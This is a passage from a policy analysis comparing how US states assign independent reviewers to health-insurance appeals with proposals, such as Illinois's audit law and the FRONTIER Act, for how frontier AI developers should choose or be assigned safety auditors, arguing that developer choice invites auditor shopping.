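Brooks and colleagues also found reviewers who upheld a refusal on the ground that the plan had used "sound medical judgment". This is more worrying, because a reviewer is supposed to decide the case afresh. A reviewer who asks only whether the insurer was reasonable leaves part of the decision to the insurer, and random assignment does not prevent that.

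Random assignment stops the insurer from exploiting the differences between IROs. Over the six years, an insurer that faced an even draw among the three would have lost about 48% of its proton cases. If it could have sent them all to IMEDECS, it would have lost 27%. It wouldn't have needed very good information to choose IMEDECS, which had the lowest rate of overturning denials in every pair of years, although IPRO's rate was nearly as low by the end. Patients' chances still depend on which IRO gets their case. Someone whose case went to IMEDECS in 2021 had a much worse chance of winning than someone whose case went to IPRO that year, for no reason connected with their cancer.

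### An outlier that nobody removes

Washington rotates cases among a larger group of IROs, and the differences there also look large. Reifman (2019), in *Six Independent Review Organizations Rule with Insurers in 80 to 89%*, used the state's online reporting tools to compare 16 of them. Reifman is a patient who was furious about how his own appeal was handled, so the post may be biased. By his figures, the share of refusals each IRO had upheld since the Affordable Care Act took effect ranged from 55.6% to 84.8%.

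Reifman sees no innocent explanation and calls the firms at the top corrupt. The New York evidence suggests that an innocent explanation is possible, because clinicians with different standards of proof can produce gaps this large. Rotation also gives an IRO little reason to please an insurer, because its decisions don't affect whether it gets the next case. But an IRO may work for insurers outside the state system, and Reifman's figures can't show whether that work affects its decisions.

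An official in the insurance commissioner's office told Reifman that results were "about 50/50", but reviewers had upheld 76.6% of refusals in 2018. Another official said that the state had removed no IRO from the rotation between 2017 and 2019. An IRO that can't lose its place for ruling against insurers has some protection. But the same security protects an IRO that is careless or far too deferential, unless the official who runs the rotation watches the results and is willing to act on them.

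The individual clinicians who make the decisions are even harder to measure. A patient usually learns which IRO has the case but not the clinician's name. NAIRO, the IROs' trade association, defends this anonymity as protection from undue influence, and reports threats and harassment against reviewers, including attempts to target their medical licences. That seems a good reason to keep the names from the parties. But anonymity also prevents the public from seeing whether a lenient IRO is lenient across its reviewers or has, for example, one lenient surgeon who decides all its spinal cases.

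Giving each IRO an equal share of cases also gives owners an incentive to set up more IROs. If ten IROs take turns, each gets a tenth of the cases. An owner of one who sets up two more under different names would hold three places out of twelve and get a quarter of the cases. Texas bars anyone from owning more than one IRO and bars two IROs from sharing an office. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for a 2013 bill shows both bans, and the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2013) confirms that the bill left them unchanged. Neither describes an owner who tried this, so the bans are better evidence of a foreseeable weakness in rotation than of actual abuse.

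New Jersey avoids these problems by contracting with a single review organisation. The state's Department of Banking and Insurance, which holds the contract, has no authority over the organisation's decisions. Insurers can't steer cases toward a preferred reviewer, but nobody can compare the organisation with its peers on the same stream of cases. If it tends to favour one side, that bias affects every patient in the state whose appeal is reviewed.

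A process that relies on a single contractor can also stop if that contractor fails. The federally run process uses Maximus. According to GetMyYes' *External Review of a Health Insurance Denial* (2026), an appeals guide updated in July, HealthCare.gov announced that this process had been temporarily unavailable since 1 July for patients in five states and most US territories. The guide doesn't give a cause.

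### Employers' plans leave almost no record

Researchers could next compare these state systems with the ERISA route, where an employer's self-insured plan hires its own IROs and rotates cases among them. If reviewers are more lenient toward the plan when it picks the pool, they should overturn fewer refusals. A better test would be to follow one IRO that works for both a state and employers' plans, and see whether it treats similar refusals differently depending on who hired it.

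No published comparison of the two routes seems to exist, and the public data wouldn't support one. Pollitz (2021) explains in *Consumer Appeal Rights in Private Health Coverage* that the federal government doesn't require group health plans to report which IROs they hire, how many external appeals they receive, or how those appeals end. Self-insured plans cover most privately insured Americans. There is therefore less evidence about the rule that gives the company more room to choose its reviewers.

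The gap isn't new. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2017) found that the department had done only limited reviews of whether self-insured plans were following the external review rules, and recommended that IROs report on the cases they decide. Seven years later, the ERISA Advisory Council (2025), which advises the department, held hearings on claims and appeals. Its draft report recommended collecting more data on health appeals, according to BenefitsLink's *More Oversight of Health Claims is Needed, ERISA Advisory Council Says* (2024).

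PLANSPONSOR's *Health Claim Denial Appeal Rates Should be Higher, Experts Argue* reported criticism of the external review process by Meiram Bendat, one of the council's witnesses and a lawyer who represents patients in disputes over mental health coverage. Bendat objects that a self-insured plan may hire an IRO that also handles its internal reviews, and may replace an IRO because of how it decides. He proposes taking selection away from these plans and sending their appeals through the federally run process.

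That argument is about what the rules permit and doesn't establish that plans behave this way. A patient who suspected it would have trouble proving it, because one lost appeal can't show a pattern and the plan doesn't have to publish the others. With so little checking, an absence of scandals on this route offers little reassurance.

Plans also decide whether a request is eligible for review, and no commissioner can overrule them. This could affect many cases. In one New Jersey reporting period, the state's reviewer accepted 1,337 of 2,239 appeals, so about two in five never got a decision on the merits. A company that screens requests itself can keep a case from every reviewer in the pool, which is more useful to it than getting a lenient reviewer.

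### When the two sides can agree on who decides

American health care has another system of outside decision-makers, and it gives the parties more say in who decides. Since 2022, the No Surprises Act has protected patients from certain unexpected bills for care outside their insurer's network. The insurer and the provider negotiate the price, mostly without the patient. If they can't settle, the case can go to what NAIRO calls "baseball-style" arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbiter picks one of the two. The parties can agree on the arbiter, and the government chooses only if they don't.

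When an insurer and a provider choose an arbiter jointly, each can refuse one known for favouring the other, a check that is missing when one side chooses alone. The check depends on both sides knowing the arbiters' habits. A company with thousands of disputes can learn them, while a small medical practice may accept whatever name it is offered. Arbiters also have a reason to stay acceptable to the parties that bring the most disputes, because being jointly chosen is one of the ways they get work.

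Again, the better test of how serious this is would be whether arbiters decide similar cases differently, and whether parties who can choose their arbiter increasingly choose those who favour them. Either side's win rate wouldn't settle the question, because the party that starts a dispute chooses which disputes are worth starting and could win most of them even before a neutral arbiter.

The arrangement depends on an opposing party who can object to the choice of reviewer. Patients are poorly placed to do this, since most will appeal only once in their lives and can't tell one IRO from another. An audit of an AI developer normally has no opposing party to object to the developer's choice of auditor.

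### Whoever writes the coverage rule can decide the case

*Rules of Medical Necessity* (Monahan and Schwarcz, 2022) describes how an insurer can lose all influence over the reviewer and still regain a good deal of control over the result. Health insurance policies have long promised to cover "medically necessary" care, and they used to define this with a broad standard, such as care "generally accepted in the medical community". A standard like that leaves a lot to judgement. Because insurers make money by refusing claims, lawmakers created checks on their judgement, including external review.

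Insurers have since been replacing the broad standard with concrete rules. A reviewer can usually weigh a rule in an internal manual against other evidence and reject it, but generally has to follow a rule that the insurer writes into the policy, because reviewers can't order coverage that the policy excludes.

Policygenius' *The quiet way health insurance companies have made it harder to get* quotes an example about weight-loss surgery. If a policy covers the operation only for people whose body mass index has been above 40 for at least a year, and a patient at 39 appeals, the reviewer must generally uphold the refusal even if she is convinced that the patient needs the surgery. The insurer didn't choose or pressure the reviewer, and it didn't need to, because it had already settled the medical question when it drafted the policy.

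The effect varies because state rules differ and leave room for interpretation, but some evidence from appeals fits the argument. In Reifman's figures for Washington, reviewers upheld 86.8% of refusals in contract disputes, the highest share for any type of dispute. Reifman also says that the IRO had a lawyer decide his own appeal as a contract question, and that nobody with medical training looked at his records. This is only his account, but it suggests that how a case is classified can determine whether anyone with medical training reviews it.

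Medicare's drug plans are a clearer example, though the limits there come largely from the public programme. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* examined appeals from 2020 to 2025 over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Few succeeded at independent review. By 2025, about half of the unsuccessful appeals involved off-label prescribing, meaning use for a purpose the regulator hasn't approved. A reviewer who upholds nearly all of those refusals may be completely independent but have very little to decide.

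In a 2021 post for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, Schwarcz and Monahan proposed a federal reform that would let reviewers set aside an insurer's detailed rules, even those in the policy. Reviewers would apply the traditional broad standard whenever a refusal rests on medical judgement.

The insurers' rules have the advantage that a patient can read them before buying the policy, and two patients with the same condition should get the same answer. When reviewers have more freedom, as in the proton therapy cases, an appeal can succeed before one clinician and fail before another on identical records. A detailed rule would remove much of that disagreement by letting the insurer decide what every reviewer must conclude, but reviewers who agree because they all apply the insurer's rule don't provide much of a check on the insurer.

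The proposed fix also has a drawback, because it would make the choice of reviewer matter more. If a policy sets the cut-off at 40, it hardly matters which IRO checks the patient's weight. Once the reviewer can consider whether this patient needs the operation, the differences between IROs matter again, and the company again has a reason to prefer a particular one.

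## The case for letting developers choose among licensed auditors

The Illinois act and the leading federal bill both let the developer choose its auditor. They try to keep the audit honest by setting who is qualified, what ties auditor and developer may have, and who receives the report. The federal bill also creates a licence for auditors, which the government can revoke. Its supporters think a market of licensed auditors would produce better audits than assignment by an official.

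### Illinois: an annual audit with no licence

Illinois became the first state to require audits of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement earlier, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation in which industry was heavily involved.

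The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to publish a plan, called a framework, for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they have complied. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

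The act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owns shares in the developer clearly has one. It is less clear whether the term covers an auditor that also sells consulting to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

The auditor delivers its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. Illinois officials therefore receive the report from the audited company, with that company's redactions. A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

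*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls the audit relatively modest because it checks whether a developer follows its own published framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Several developers have published commitments too vague to audit. Technology trade groups opposed the requirement as premature, since there were no certified auditors or settled methods, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

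### The FRONTIER Act: two tiers, and a licence for the upper one

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

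The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps an Illinois-style audit for large developers and requires very large ones to undergo a more demanding assessment in addition to the audit. All three duties below apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
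|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Above $500 million in the previous year | Above $50 million over three years | Above $5 billion over three years |
| Spending on AI development | No test | At least $1 billion over three years | At least $10 billion over three years |
| Who examines the developer | A competent third party | A competent third party | A licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |
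| Main question | Has the developer complied with the act? | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would get deficiencies corrected, and its staff's qualifications. To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The bill bans result-based pay for the lower-tier auditor but leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations.

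Once hired, the IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

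This is a large improvement on private contracts. The IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff, its work covers models the developer uses only internally, and it must report any material limit on what it could see.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the same two representatives released in June 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft, every developer with revenue above $500 million would have needed a licensed IVO. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, would have issued the licences on a budget of $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act reserves IVOs for fewer companies and gives the licensing to the new Under Secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the later bill, also from Trahan's office, mentions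 no comparable budget, and the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a similar complaint. The implementing office's resources matter because it would have to notice when an IVO was too lenient.

Some states are trying the idea on a smaller scale. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut's pilot lets a state department approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed.

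### Why supporters want developers to choose

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most developed case for the FRONTIER Act. He argues that technical standards written into a statute will soon be wrong. They may even regulate the wrong thing, if a system's safety comes to depend less on the underlying model than on how a customer has modified it. In his view, the law should therefore set the goal and let specialists work out how to test for it. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways to meet the government's objectives.

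King expects competition to bring in people whom a government agency would struggle to recruit, such as former engineers from the major AI companies, insurance industry veterans and experts from AI safety institutes. Each new firm would build a track record, and no developer wants an auditor that is known to be slow or incompetent or that charges more than its rivals. The Commerce Department could also strip a firm of its licence for "biased or shoddy work". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the earlier draft similarly calls private organisations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

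A developer also knows things about itself that an official doesn't. If its hardest problem is protecting model weights on an unusual computing system, it can look for a firm whose engineers know how to secure that kind of system, while an official choosing from a list might send experts in biological weapons.

Because the bill requires ongoing assessment, continuity may be another argument for letting developers choose their auditors. An auditor that has followed a company for three years knows which internal tools changed last month and which manager routinely says fixes are nearly done when they aren't. A new auditor would need months to learn this, and would find it hard to meet the seven-day deadline for supplemental reports without it. But continuity depends on how long an engagement lasts, so an official could get the same benefit by assigning an auditor for three years.

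Trust is harder to build when the auditor is assigned. The law can make a developer hand over documents, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer their worries. A developer may be more open with an auditor it trusts to keep its secrets. But METR's account of its pilot suggests that the same trust can make an auditor less willing to publish what it learns.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that large developers choose and hire an independent auditor every year, as in Illinois. CAISI, a government body, would also evaluate the most capable models before release, and organisations it certifies would carry out periodic technical assessments. OpenAI wants "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". It doesn't specify who would choose the certified organisation for each assessment.

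OpenAI has an interest in these rules because it would be subject to them, but the government test it proposes would help limit auditor shopping. If CAISI found a serious problem in a model whose developer had just received a clean audit, people would question the auditor. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical reading published under the same title, Khan (2026) adds that the network of private assessors doesn't exist yet. Khan thinks that with roughly five leading developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent.

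Fathom, a nonprofit that has spent two years promoting IVOs and takes no money from AI companies, also wants a competitive market. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls OpenAI's plan the weakest of three proposals at separating developers from the organisations that test their models. It objects that developers would hire their own auditors, with no government licence or rules on financial independence. The FRONTIER Act would fix this licensing problem for the largest developers and still let them choose among the licence holders.

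In the same piece, Fathom says verification should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, but concedes that a competitive marketplace "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one".

In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, companies voluntarily seek certification to earn a "gold standard" seal. The seal is worth paying for only if customers, insurers and courts respect the certifier, so a company has some reason to pick a strict one. When the law requires an audit, a developer needs a licensed auditor even if nobody respects the auditor's report. Some developers will still want a respected auditor, but those that only want to pass will look for the most lenient one.

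### A licence sets only a minimum

Licensing can keep out incompetent firms and those with forbidden ties, but it can't make the remaining firms equally strict. In the earlier example of five reviewers, a company free to choose could expect a strictness of 0.20. Excluding the most lenient reviewer would raise that to 0.30, still well below the 0.45 the company could expect from a random draw among the other four.

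The FRONTIER Act leaves IVOs unusually wide room to differ above the minimum. An IVO must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Two honest IVOs might agree that a model could speed up drug discovery and might also help someone build a biological weapon. They could still disagree about the chance of an attack, the value of the drugs and how to weigh one against the other. Reviewers of proton therapy disagreed a great deal over a narrower question, even though they had patients' records and published studies to consult.

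The bill also encourages IVOs to use different methods. Each IVO has its own plan, and Fathom praises the bill for licensing competitors and letting them improve their methods. This variety is sensible while nobody knows the best way to audit these companies, because it lets the field learn. But a developer choosing an IVO is also choosing which tests it will face, so variety gives a developer shopping for a lenient auditor more options.

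A developer may be able to find out which firm is the most lenient before choosing one. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins, to find and fix problems early. That's reasonable advice, but a company that commissioned trials from three firms would also learn which one found the least, and it could hire that firm for the required audit. Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act expressly prohibits this.

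King is right that developers will avoid slow and expensive auditors, but competition on price and speed also needs care because thorough audits usually take longer and cost more. A developer notices the bill and the delay, but it has much less reason to care about a missed deficiency that harms other people, at least until something goes wrong.

### Losing the licence

Supporters' main answer is that an IVO can lose its licence, and with it all its work for the largest developers. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke one:

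- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has broken its other duties under the bill.

The fourth is aimed most directly at leniency, but an IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that stays silent to please a client therefore risks losing its licence. That should make IVOs stricter, provided they think the government will find out.

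But finding out is hard. The case for private verifiers rests largely on the claim that government understands these systems less well than the companies that build them. To revoke a licence on the fourth ground, the Under Secretary would have to show that a model fell short of a standard that the government had handed to IVOs because it couldn't easily apply it itself. Accidents or attacks will reveal some failures, but the regime is meant to prevent catastrophes, so regulators can't wait for many of those.

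A hypothetical example shows how weak the threat could be. Suppose an IVO with a strictness of 0.4 writes four reports a year, and in half of those cases there is a real deficiency to find. It misses 60% of these deficiencies, or 1.2 a year. If one in fifty missed deficiencies leads to visible harm, the IVO can expect to be embarrassed about once in 42 years, while its clients decide far more often whether to keep it.

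The bill also removes most of the threat of lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed becomes real. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that deliberately ignored a danger would owe nothing for purely financial damage, however large.

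A decent argument for immunity is that a small auditor couldn't survive one claim over a disaster of that size, so without protection the market might consist of a few large firms or none at all. But fear of lawsuits helps keep auditors in other fields careful. With that fear mostly gone, careful auditing would depend more on the licence and on reputation. AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk.

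### Simultaneous reports and second assessments

The FRONTIER Act would also require each report to go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not read a damning report, dismiss the auditor and look for another before any official knew. Each side must keep the full report for five years, and the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days, so an outsider could compare one IVO's findings with another's.

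None of this helps if the developer chose a lenient IVO at the start. The government then receives a favourable report at the same time as the developer. Published reports can also help a developer find the lenient firms, just as published appeal decisions could help an insurer. The bill sets no limit on replacing an IVO between reports. The Under Secretary would see a new name on the next report, but the developer wouldn't have to explain the change.

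Ad hoc assessments are a better answer. At any time, the Under Secretary could require a very large developer to get an extra assessment, or require a licensed IVO to submit one, in order to check earlier findings, see whether the developer has made its fixes, or respond to a major change in risk. The IVO in the invented example would then have more to fear than an accident. If the Under Secretary had a second IVO, with strictness of 0.9, re-examine one of its four reports each year, that check would expose a missed deficiency about once every four years:

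0.5 (there is a real deficiency) × 0.6 (the first IVO missed it) × 0.9 (the second finds it) = 0.27 a year

That assumes the two IVOs' mistakes are unrelated. If they use similar tests, the second is more likely to miss what the first missed.

The result depends heavily on who does the second assessment, and the bill doesn't settle who chooses the assessor. If the developer may choose, and hires another IVO with strictness of 0.4, the figure falls to 0.12 a year, or about once in eight years. If the original IVO repeats its own work, the check may expose almost nothing. The bill lets the Under Secretary require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, and obliges developers to give "an IVO" the access it needs. A confident Under Secretary could read those words as permission to send in a firm that the developer hadn't chosen, but a developer's lawyers would probably read them as covering only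 its existing IVO.

So the most effective check in the licensed-market model may be a limited power to assign auditors, if the bill grants one. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that lets the Under Secretary name the IVO for an ad hoc assessment. Developers would keep their regular auditors, and whatever continuity and trust that brings, but neither the developer nor its auditor could count on that auditor being the only one to assess the developer.

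Developers' temptation to shop for a lenient auditor also depends on the consequences of a bad report. As written, the FRONTIER Act has no specific penalty for a developer that refuses a recommended fix, as long as it answers the IVO and files its reports, though later regulations could make some fixes compulsory. Apart from an emergency order, the main consequence of an adverse finding is publicity. Fathom wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Those tools would make good audits more useful, but they would also give developers more reason to avoid a strict auditor.

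### Two markets where the client already chooses

The European Union has run a version of this under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire and pay an independent auditor every year. Its independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor can't sell the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The fee can't depend on the result. A platform that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

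The first reports became public in late 2024, and some contained negative findings. Auditors can therefore publicly fault the companies that hire them, which counts against the view that a paid audit is always a rubber stamp. The reports are weak evidence about auditor shopping, however, because each platform had only one auditor, so there was no second audit of the same conduct to compare. A better test would be to check whether platforms' auditors had reported the breaches that the European Commission later established through its own investigations.

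The EU doesn't license these auditors, so its experience can't show what a licence adds. Carbon markets are a closer comparison. Companies that sell carbon credits must hire an accredited auditor to verify how much their projects have reduced emissions. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) describes a study of projects that others had already flagged for overstating their credits. Auditors had initially verified all of them, and two-thirds of the auditors involved, each accredited by the standard-setter Verra, had missed the flaws. Cynthia Giles, a former adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency who co-wrote the study, blames the structure of the system more than the individual auditors.

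The researchers deliberately picked bad projects, so two-thirds isn't the failure rate for carbon audits in general. The study also had no comparison group with assigned auditors, who might have missed the same flaws if the official methods were poor. But the finding shows that accreditation can leave many auditors on the list who miss serious problems.

Verra rejects the argument that auditors can't be independent of the companies that hire them. Its *Beyond the Headlines* points out that the party seeking certification usually pays, in finance and food safety as well as carbon markets, and asks who else would. Verra thinks the system of oversight around the auditor is what matters. This is a fair defence of letting the client pay, but a weaker one of letting the client choose. A company can pay for a reviewer it didn't choose, as insurers do in state-run health insurance appeals.

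## The case for having an outside body assign the auditor

Assigning AI auditors in the same way would do two things that a licence can't. It would stop a developer from picking the most lenient firm on the list. In the earlier example of five reviewers, that change alone doubled expected strictness. It would also mean that an auditor's next job didn't depend on pleasing its current client.

Careful developers could benefit as well. When a developer hires its own auditor and gets a clean report, outsiders may wonder whether it shopped around for a lenient auditor. They have less reason to wonder when an outside body picks the auditor at random.

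### Proposals that move the choice

Anthropic, which would itself have to undergo these audits, has suggested a form of assignment. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) warns of "evaluator shopping", its term for auditor shopping, and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases".

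The suggestion is tentative. The framework's main rule on outside evaluation would require developers to "regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator", so developers would choose their own evaluators. The framework later mentions random assignment as something agencies could add. It also doesn't define a high-stakes case. If developers used their own risk assessments to decide which audits were high-stakes, they would have much the same power as self-insured health plans that decide which appeals are eligible for review.

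Anthropic also lists options for stopping unsafe models. Under one of them, an agency could seek a fine if the evaluator wasn't sufficiently disinterested or qualified, or bar the developer from deploying further models until it had fixed the problem. The developer would still choose the auditor, but an official could reject a bad choice afterwards. That should deter the worst choices, though a company could still pick the most lenient auditor the agency would tolerate.

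In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them as long as the pay didn't depend on the results. Those terms would allow either the developer or an official to choose the evaluator. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

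Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a further plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It names five principles for legislation, including "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Stated that broadly, these two principles concern how closely outsiders look at a developer, and a law could satisfy both even if the developer picked the outsiders.

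When embedded evaluation is voluntary, developers choose their own assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four credible partners, although he thinks their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. So a developer can choose well when it wants to, but nothing obliges it to choose equally well next year or after an embarrassing report.

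Anthropic mentions a common industry fund as one way to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would also select the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies by the paper's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move to another company after a set period.

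This plan is attractive because it needs no new law, since developers could set up the fund by agreement. But without a law to bind it, a developer that disliked its assessors could stop paying or refuse them access.

### Officials who appoint experts, or do the work themselves

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint experts to do so on its behalf. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and fine a company that refuses. The experts must have up-to-date technical knowledge and be independent of every AI provider. The article gives the audited company no role in choosing them. Large online platforms, by contrast, hire their own auditors under the Digital Services Act.

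However, the Commission can order an evaluation under Article 92 only to check a company's compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A developer can't rule out an evaluation, but it can go years without one. The Commission also picks the experts rather than drawing them at random. This keeps the company from influencing the choice, but an official who wanted a particular answer could still pick experts likely to give it.

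Some people think government staff should do the evaluating. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the evidence was sensitive or expensive to check, and a few firms dominated the industry. Frontier AI probably meets most of those conditions, although the paper treats the severity of its risks as unsettled.

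They would therefore have public bodies, or experts those bodies appoint, run the sensitive tests that involve looking inside a model for dangers such as help with biological weapons. A private market under public oversight could handle audits of governance and much of security, along with standard benchmarks that require only a model's answers.

Stein and colleagues add that an auditor appointed by a public body has a reason to do good work instead of being lenient, because it wants that body to reappoint it. But they take this claim from earlier research on auditing. Their own comparison shows who audits in each industry and doesn't measure which auditors miss the most.

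Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that direct government evaluation in a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public employees, with up to a dozen auditors gathering evidence on a single threat. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that OpenAI's proposed requirement for government testing before release would be only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. Anthropic thinks a government agency should ideally do this work eventually, but it would start with private evaluators because the public capacity doesn't exist.

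### Rebuilding the appeal rules for AI audits

A government would need far fewer officials to assign private auditors than to do the audits itself, and state insurance departments already assign private reviewers to thousands of health insurance appeals a year. The design below is hypothetical and doesn't come from any bill, company or think tank. It adapts seven rules from state external review to frontier AI audits, using parts of published proposals where they help.

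| Rule | What it does in health appeals | Hypothetical AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Keeps out reviewers without accreditation or clinical expertise | Only licensed IVOs, each obliged to accept the audits it draws |
| Conflict screen | Removes reviewers with ties to the insurer, patient, doctor or manufacturer | Removes firms with ties to the developer or its rivals, then checks each member of the team |
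| Random draw or rotation | Stops either side picking the reviewer for a case | A random draw for a three-year term, with a second auditor drawn for one extra report |
| Fixed fee | Makes it hard for an insurer to use the bill as pressure | Official hourly rates and a minimum number of hours, paid from a common fund |
| No contingent pay | Stops the insurer paying more for a favourable decision | The same ban, plus a ban on other work for the developer |
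| Limited rejection | Lets a party remove a reviewer with a conflict | One objection, with evidence, which an official decides |
| Published assignments | Lets outsiders see who is eligible or who decided past cases | Publication of the pool, every exclusion, and the result of each draw |

Anthropic's ratings would change how the approved list works. Suppose again that five auditors have strictness of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If an agency correctly identifies the three strictest and draws only from them, average strictness rises from 0.40 to 0.50. If its ratings reward something unrelated to strictness, such as well-written reports, the average stays around 0.40. If they favour auditors who never cause trouble, the average could fall to 0.30, the same as when a company builds its own pool of three.

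An agency can judge the rigour of an auditor's public reasoning from the auditor's reports, but it can't see the deficiencies the auditor missed. So it might be wise at first to use ratings only to exclude auditors whose work is plainly poor.

The conflict screen needs to cover individuals as well as firms. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors may recruit from AI companies, and that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. A senior tester could therefore own a stake in the company under audit even if the audit firm owned none. The official could screen firms before the draw, and the firm selected could then remove people with conflicts from its team. Texas handles IROs and their clinicians in much the same way.

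A conflict screen also gives developers a way to influence which auditor they get. In the example, a developer could give small consulting contracts to the two strictest auditors, whose strictness is 0.5 and 0.6. The screen would then exclude both, and the average strictness of the remaining three would be 0.30. So an auditor on the list shouldn't be allowed to sell any other service to a developer it might be assigned to audit. This is stricter than most states' rules for IROs, which often let IROs work for insurers outside the appeal system.

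Random draws suit AI audits better than rotation. Patients' appeals come at unpredictable times, but the FRONTIER Act would require a report at least every six months. Under a simple rotation, a developer could therefore work out years ahead when a lenient auditor was due and delay a risky release until then. A draw held shortly before each term would give it much less warning.

The three-year term is a concession to people who want continuity, and the developer couldn't end it early. If the draw produced an auditor with the wrong specialists, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would partly address the problem by letting an IVO subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the result. The subcontractor would face the same conflict and confidentiality rules.

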